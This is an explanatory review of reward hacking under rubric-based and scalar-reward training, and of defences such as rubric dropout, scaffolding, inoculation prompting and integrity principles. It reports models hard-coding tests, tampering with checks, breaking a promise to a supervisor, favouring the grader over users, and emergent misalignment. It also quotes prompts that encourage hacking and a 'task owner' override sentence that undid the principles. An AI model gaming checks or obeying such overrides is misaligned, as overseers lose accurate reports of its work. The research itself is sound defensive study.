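Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy finds a bias sooner when the feature tends to accompany good answers. This is plausible, because training then reinforces the feature along with the quality. But the features found early had ratios close to 1, so they were hardly more common in good answers than in others. The results show more clearly that a policy takes longer to find a feature that mostly appears in poor answers. There were only six runs, and the features could also differ in other ways that affect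 the timing.

Once exploitation begins, how quickly it spreads seems to depend on how easily the policy can produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the format in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%. The format also spread much more slowly than the others did.

A bias that a policy finds late can still do the most damage. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a bonus raised its score to 47.4. Policies that exploited particular words or blessings scored 44.4 and 43.2, still slightly above the original, but the policy that praised itself scored 36.1. Self-praise is a familiar hack, and Sun and colleagues had written a principle against it, but a trial run of 300 steps would have missed it.

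### The same pattern with scalar reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already measured how quality declines when a policy trains too long on a scalar reward model. Collecting enough human grades would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When a policy trained on one of these, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

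gold score = d · (α − β · ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the results.

The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, it peaks at 1.4 when d = 2.7. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises the score there to 1.8. Gao and colleagues found that α hardly changed with the size of the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a policy could improve for longer and reach a higher peak.

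More preference data also raised the peak, but with diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that, in tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under that rule, each doubling of the data adds less than the one before. A plain logarithm, under which each doubling adds the same amount, fitted almost as well.

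Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in quality with DPO-style methods.

Training on rubrics resembles training against a learned reward model in several ways. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one but overoptimized about as much. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments, exploitation likewise rose by similar amounts across three policy sizes. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Similarly, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a stronger KL penalty restored the score on the physicians' criteria only when the policy had stopped learning. Judge size also seems to matter. Across 16 combinations of policy and judge in *Scaling Laws for Generative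 Reward Models* (2026), larger judges were associated with higher peak quality, although the same model measured quality and selected the checkpoints.

Training a scalar reward model on more labels from the gold model brings it closer to the gold model, whereas improving a verifier brings it closer to the rubric as written, including the rubric's gaps. However, a developer can look for gaps by reading the rubric, which is much easier than finding them in a scalar model's weights. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues trained matching policies on both kinds of reward, so their results don't show which kind a policy exploits sooner.

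### Knowing when to stop

If quality rises and then falls, the simplest remedy is to stop training at the peak. The verifier's own score can't show where that is, because it keeps rising, and asking three frontier models to check every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers. They then compare the probability of those answers with and without the rubric in the prompt:

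gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with it.

If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. The closer the gap is to zero, the more the policy answers as if the rubric were in its prompt.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. In medical runs with the weak verifier and three sizes of policy, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the verifier's highest score. The gap is therefore an accurate signal of when to stop, but stopping at the right time gained less than two points. The gap also can't reveal a fault in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, it kept improving until near the end,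 but judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

Wang and colleagues tested a language model agent that reads training logs and compares early answers with late ones. The agent found the exploitation in all six CHERRL runs and placed its start inside the reference interval or at most six steps outside it. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Each run contained only one added bias, so ordinary training would be a harder test.

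### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make individual criteria harder to exploit by leaving a random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria out of the reward at each training step. All answers in a GRPO group shared the same remaining criteria, which avoids the unfair comparisons that principle drift causes.

Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers still lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 points for the first answer and 1 point for the second. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on one trick. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

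They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and checked them every 20 steps with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench-Hard and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Test | Best score, no dropout | Best score, 50% dropout | Late score, no dropout | Late score, 50% dropout |
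|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout and 21.5 without it. The peak scores were similar, so dropout would help little if a developer could stop training at the peak.

Rubrics often contain redundant criteria. If two criteria cover the same requirement and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes the requirement half of the time, and it gave better results than independent dropout in both fields and at every model size. By contrast, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the late medical score to 27.0, below the score from unmodified training, possibly because the policy was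 learning to exploit those criteria.

Because the stronger judge also graded with rubrics, the experiment shows that dropout reduces wrongly given credit, but not that it protects qualities the rubrics omit.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before the policy exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that does this. A language model writes an answer that should pass every criterion but has a serious fault. For example, an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia would pass a rubric that checks only the name. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the faulty answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria. It repeats this for up to seven rounds.

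RubricArmor's repaired rubrics identified the better answer in 77.1% of pairs, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists. When the researchers trained three policies with GRPO, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

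Some of RubricArmor's leads were small, and the evidence about reward hacking is indirect. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a competing method scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval (40.0 against 39.6), but RubricArmor scored higher after an adjustment for length (33.6 against 31.9), which suggests that its policy relied less on long answers. The researchers didn't track a stronger judge's score during training, as Yang, Guo and colleagues had done, so it isn't known whether the repairs delay the peak in that score.

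*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) shows why such estimates need care. The benchmark uses tasks that can't be completed as asked and records which claims the evidence permits. On 45 difficult cases, dishonest answers exploited the generated rubrics at least 36% of the time but never exploited rubrics faithful to that record. When the researchers changed only how they verified the exploits, the rate for one rubric generator ranged from 33% to 76%.

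### Adding penalties

Most rubrics reward answers for what they include, so a natural remedy is to add criteria for what an answer should avoid. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes ProRubric, a method that groups a rubric's criteria into two to five parts and gives each part a clause describing a failure, such as delaying urgent care. An answer earns credit for a part only if it meets all of that part's criteria and doesn't trigger the clause. The table shows, in points, how edits to the untrained model's answers changed the reward.

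| Edit | Sum of criteria | Grouped criteria | Grouped, with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

The failure clauses penalized needless tests, as intended. After training with ProRubric, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 for ordinary rubric training, and its HealthBench score also improved. But the untrained model had scored 54.1, so ProRubric recovered only about 38% of the points lost under ordinary rubric training. Grouping the original criteria had recovered a third, and scoring the whole list at once had recovered nearly 40%. Most of ProRubric's benefit on this measure may therefore come from combining the criteria differently rather than from the penalties.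 On both science benchmarks, ProRubric did slightly worse than ordinary rubric training.

### What happens after a length penalty

Length seems the easiest fault to penalize because a program can measure it exactly. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a scalar reward model, subtracting λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, with four runs for each value of λ.

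| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the policy more confident and less accurate on open questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy on open questions stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. When a developer stops one feature from raising the score, training can favour another feature that also raises it. Cutting words may also remove expressions of doubt directly, which would raise confidence even if the reward model didn't reward it.

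They prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, because the moved bias appears only in the answers the new policy writes. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule this out. They recommend optimizing against the corrected reward and then measuring at least the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting answers. A developer who adds "be concise" to a rubric could run the same check, although the experiment didn't use a rubric.

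## Stating principles to the model being trained

Giving principles to the policy can help where giving them to the judge can't. Suppose a judge has the criterion "names cellular respiration" for the mitochondria question. If none of the eight answers in a GRPO group mentions respiration, the criterion has no effect on training. A policy with the same criterion in its prompt will probably write an answer that mentions respiration, which training can then reinforce.

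What the policy learns depends on when the principles are in its prompt. Developers can use one prompt when the policy writes an answer for training, another when the algorithm adjusts the probability of that answer, and a third when people use the finished model.

| Method | Writing training answers | Adjusting their probability | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric scaffolding | Criteria, later withdrawn | No criteria | No criteria |
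| Deliberative alignment (first stage) | Rules | No rules | No rules |
| Inoculation prompting | With or without the request | Request for unwanted behaviour | No request |
| Principles in an agent's prompt | No training | No training | Principles |

### Criteria as temporary help

In rubric-scaffolded reinforcement learning, which Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, the grader scores answers against a rubric as usual, but early in training the policy gets some of the criteria too. Within a group of eight answers, the first prompt contains the whole rubric, the last contains none of it, and the others fall in between. With 14 criteria, the eight prompts would contain 14, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. These numbers shrink during training. At each step, the method multiplies them by

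share = 1 / (1 + e^(125 · (t − 0.2))),

where t is the fraction of training completed. The share is 92% when t is 0.18, 50% when t is 0.20 and 8% when t is 0.22. From about a quarter of the way through, the policy gets no criteria at all.

Even while the prompts contain criteria, the update uses the probability of the answer given only the question. If the policy mentions respiration because a criterion in the prompt called for it, training makes the policy more likely to mention it without that criterion.

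The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All three trained versions used rubric scores as the reward.

| Test | Before training | No criteria in prompt | All criteria throughout | Criteria withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (500 cases) | 23.4 | 52.0 | 36.8 | 56.4 |
| LLMEval-Med | 48.0 | 56.5 | 56.1 | 65.3 |
| MedQA (multiple choice) | 61.8 | 62.3 | 57.9 | 63.5 |
| WritingBench | 45.2 | 53.7 | 45.9 | 56.1 |
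| IFEval | 71.0 | 75.1 | 71.9 | 75.3 |

The benefit remained after the criteria were withdrawn, and withdrawing them was essential, since the policy that always had them did worse than the one that never did. Zhou and colleagues think that keeping the criteria too long makes a policy overfit to them and neglect the original question. Giving the policy the full rubric for all eight answers in a group also worked less well than varying how much of it each answer got, probably because the answers became too similar for GRPO to learn much from comparing them.

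Most of the gain on HealthBench came from using the rubric as a reward, and scaffolding added 4.4 points. It added only 1.4 points when the researchers first fine-tuned the policy on answers from GPT-4.1. With the base version of the model, scaffolding after fine-tuning was 1.1 points worse than rubric rewards alone. These results fit the idea that scaffolding mainly helps a policy find good answers, which example answers also do. The small gains on MedQA suggest that training improved the completeness of the policy's medical answers more than its medical knowledge.

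### Rules the model learns to reason from

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a similar change of prompt to teach written safety rules. A model first receives requests with the relevant rules in its prompt, reasons about how they apply, and answers. A judge that has the rules selects the best examples. The developer then removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers. In a second stage, the developer uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that the judge finds consistent with the rules.

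Constitutional AI also fine-tuned a model on answers that principles had shaped, but without the critiques that led to those answers. Deliberative alignment trains the model to recall the rules in its reasoning. When asked about medication doses, for example, the model might recall a rule about self-harm, consider whether the user seems at risk, and then decide how to answer.

The finished model no longer has the rules in its prompt, so any effect they still have on its behaviour was learned in training. But a model can learn to follow rules only when it expects someone to check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues that used deliberative alignment to train models against scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. The more aware the model was of its graders during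 training, the less well the results carried over to new situations.

### Requesting the unwanted behaviour

When developers know that the training data or the reward encourages bad behaviour but can't easily fix it, they can use inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompts to ask for that behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on programming answers that all cheated by hard-coding the result of a visible test. They added instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to the training prompts. When tested without the instruction, the model cheated less and wrote more correct programs than a model trained on the same answers with ordinary prompts. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it also wrote more correct programs than it had before training.

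The proposed explanation is that the model can associate cheating with the request instead of learning to cheat in general. Suppose a model chooses between an honest program and a cheating one. Fine-tuning on the cheating program pushes the model towards it in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If p is 0.1 under an ordinary prompt, the push is 0.9. If the request raises p to 0.8, the push is only 0.2.

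On this account, prompts that draw out more of the behaviour before training should protect better against it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between these two effects in four experiments on cheating, sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", worked much less well in the cheating experiment, so changing the prompt between training and testing isn't enough.

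Two results fit the account less well. The prompts protected Qwen2-7B even though none of them made it cheat before training. Training may have taught the model to connect the request with cheating. A one-word change also mattered in the sycophancy experiment, where "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

In the cheating experiment, every inoculation prompt worked better than ordinary training followed by a test-time instruction to write a general solution. But the protection seemed to weaken with longer training in two of the experiments, and one model became more willing to cheat when asked to. Inoculation also requires the developer to know about the unwanted behaviour in advance.

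These experiments used fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own answers, so a prompt that requests cheating can also lead to more of it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes five prompts that range from encouraging hacks to condemning them. One calls reward hacking helpful and requests it at every opportunity. Another says that the only goal is to pass the grading script. A third is neutral about hacks, a fourth prohibits them, and the last also says that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them. If the proposed explanation is right, the last two could backfire when the reward still favours hacks, because training would then reinforce disobedience as well as hacking.

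Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production reinforcement learning. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the method substantially reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's November 2025 study. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other situations. In Anthropic's case, the aim is to stop reward hacking from leading to other misconduct, even if the hacking continues.

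### When the old prompt returns

Inoculation reduces the unwanted behaviour once the prompt is removed, but the behaviour can return when something like the prompt comes back. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, nine of them rarely or never identified themselves as Hitler.

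With the instruction present, those nine models identified themselves as Hitler almost every time. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also triggered the behaviour in some of them, as did the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A different inoculation prompt worked better, and only wording very close to it brought the behaviour back. The training seems to have tied the behaviour to features of the prompt that are hard to predict.

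Dubiński and colleagues also tried to make the training more like reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers, and then asked it unrelated questions. With the same prompt in place, 11.6% of its replies were misaligned when it had been trained on its own answers, and 21.6% when it had been trained on another model's. After training on its own answers, benign and opposite versions of the prompt no longer triggered any misalignment. But in a similar test with Qwen3-32B, using the model's own answers didn't substantially help. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the misalignment but didn't eliminate it.

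A developer who tests an inoculated model only with ordinary prompts could therefore miss the behaviour. The tests should include the inoculation prompt, close variants of it and its opposite.

### Integrity principles in an agent's prompt

Principles can also go into a finished model's prompt, without further training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (October 2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks whose tests contained deliberate errors, so that only a hack could pass them. They added nine "Integrity Principles" to the system prompt, which require the model to write genuine solutions and report impossible tasks, and prohibit hard-coding answers and tampering with tests. The model also had to cite the relevant principles before writing code and again after every failed test.

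| Outcome | Without principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked the impossible tests | 27% | 2% |
| Submitted an honest attempt | 60% | 78% |
| Solved the original tasks | 75% | 77% |

Each percentage comes from 60 runs, so hacking fell from 16 runs to one. The principles didn't reduce the model's ability to solve the original tasks.

However, Meek and colleagues undid most of the reduction in hacking by adding a sentence to the user's message. The sentence, attributed to the "task owner", said that the only goal was to pass the tests and that any rule preventing this didn't apply. The second principle already told the model to ignore such instructions, so the failure didn't come from a missing rule.

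The prompt didn't change the model's weights, so it can't affect later sessions that omit it. Meek and colleagues reproduced much of its effect by changing the model's activations instead. They averaged the activations from passages where the model cited the principles, subtracted the average for its other reasoning, and added the difference to the model's activations while it worked without the principles. Hacking fell to 3%, but the model also solved slightly fewer of the original tasks (68% or 72%, depending on the strength of the change). The developer also has to keep altering the activations whenever the model is in use.

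Principle-guided decoding strengthens a principle in the prompt by changing how the model picks each token. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, calculate the probability of a token with the principle in the prompt and without it. Leaving out a term for the previous token, the new probability is proportional to

p_with · (p_with / p_without)^(1/β),

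where a smaller β gives a stronger effect. The self-internalization gap makes a similar comparison, but uses it to decide when to stop training. Suppose the principle "be brief" raises the probability of ending an answer here from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers the probability of continuing from 0.6 to 0.4. With β at 1, the probability of ending becomes 0.77.

Zhu and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models on dialogue, summaries and personalized answers, and report results that match or beat those of competing methods. But the calculation amplifies everything the principle changes, so if "be brief" also makes the model less likely to include a warning, the calculation lowers that likelihood further. The effect ends when the developer removes the principle, as with an ordinary prompt.

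### When the policy knows what the grader wants

A model that has learned what its grader rewards may pursue that instead of what its users or developers want. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a reward-seeking model then behaves like a well-intentioned one.

Their test therefore puts the two in conflict. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, saying that the grader prefers one programming style and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. Describing only the grader's preference wouldn't have been enough, because the model might have assumed that users shared it. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure is

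gap = logit(R when the grader prefers it) − logit(R when the other party prefers it),

where logit(R) = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, all without safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. When two of those other parties conflicted with each other, the model's preference between them changed little during training, so a general increase in deference to authority doesn't explain the result.

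They also tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the logit scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The change came from the documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty, which made the late version far more honest once it believed them. With the documents about task completion, it broke its promise at a similar rate to before. Stating a principle as the grader's preference could therefore improve a model's behaviour while making that behaviour depend on the grader.

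Training that rewards hacking may strengthen this tendency. On one programming test, changing the documents shifted the style of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average. The shift was 86 points for a version that had learned to hack its tests.

These beliefs came from fine-tuning. When Højmark and colleagues instead stated the grader's preference in the prompt, both the early and the late version of o3 still shifted towards it, but the late version didn't consistently shift more than the early one. The researchers think this is because the late version reasons more about whether it is being tested. It was also worse at following instructions in general, which would reduce its response to any prompt. With GPT-5.5, which had undergone safety training, adding one line to the user's message could turn a clear shift towards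 the grader's preference into a slight shift away from it.

The evidence of an increase comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. Later versions also mentioned the invented documents more often in their reasoning, and these mentions were almost always about the grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues considered whether better recall could explain the increase and concluded that it couldn't adequately do so.

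Rubric scaffolding gives the policy the grader's criteria, so it could encourage reward-seeking. It could also discourage it, if the policy learns to treat the criteria as part of the task. The o3 experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because it didn't vary whether the policy had the grader's criteria during reinforcement learning. A direct test would train one policy with scaffolding and another without it, then apply the same pair of conflicting document sets to both.
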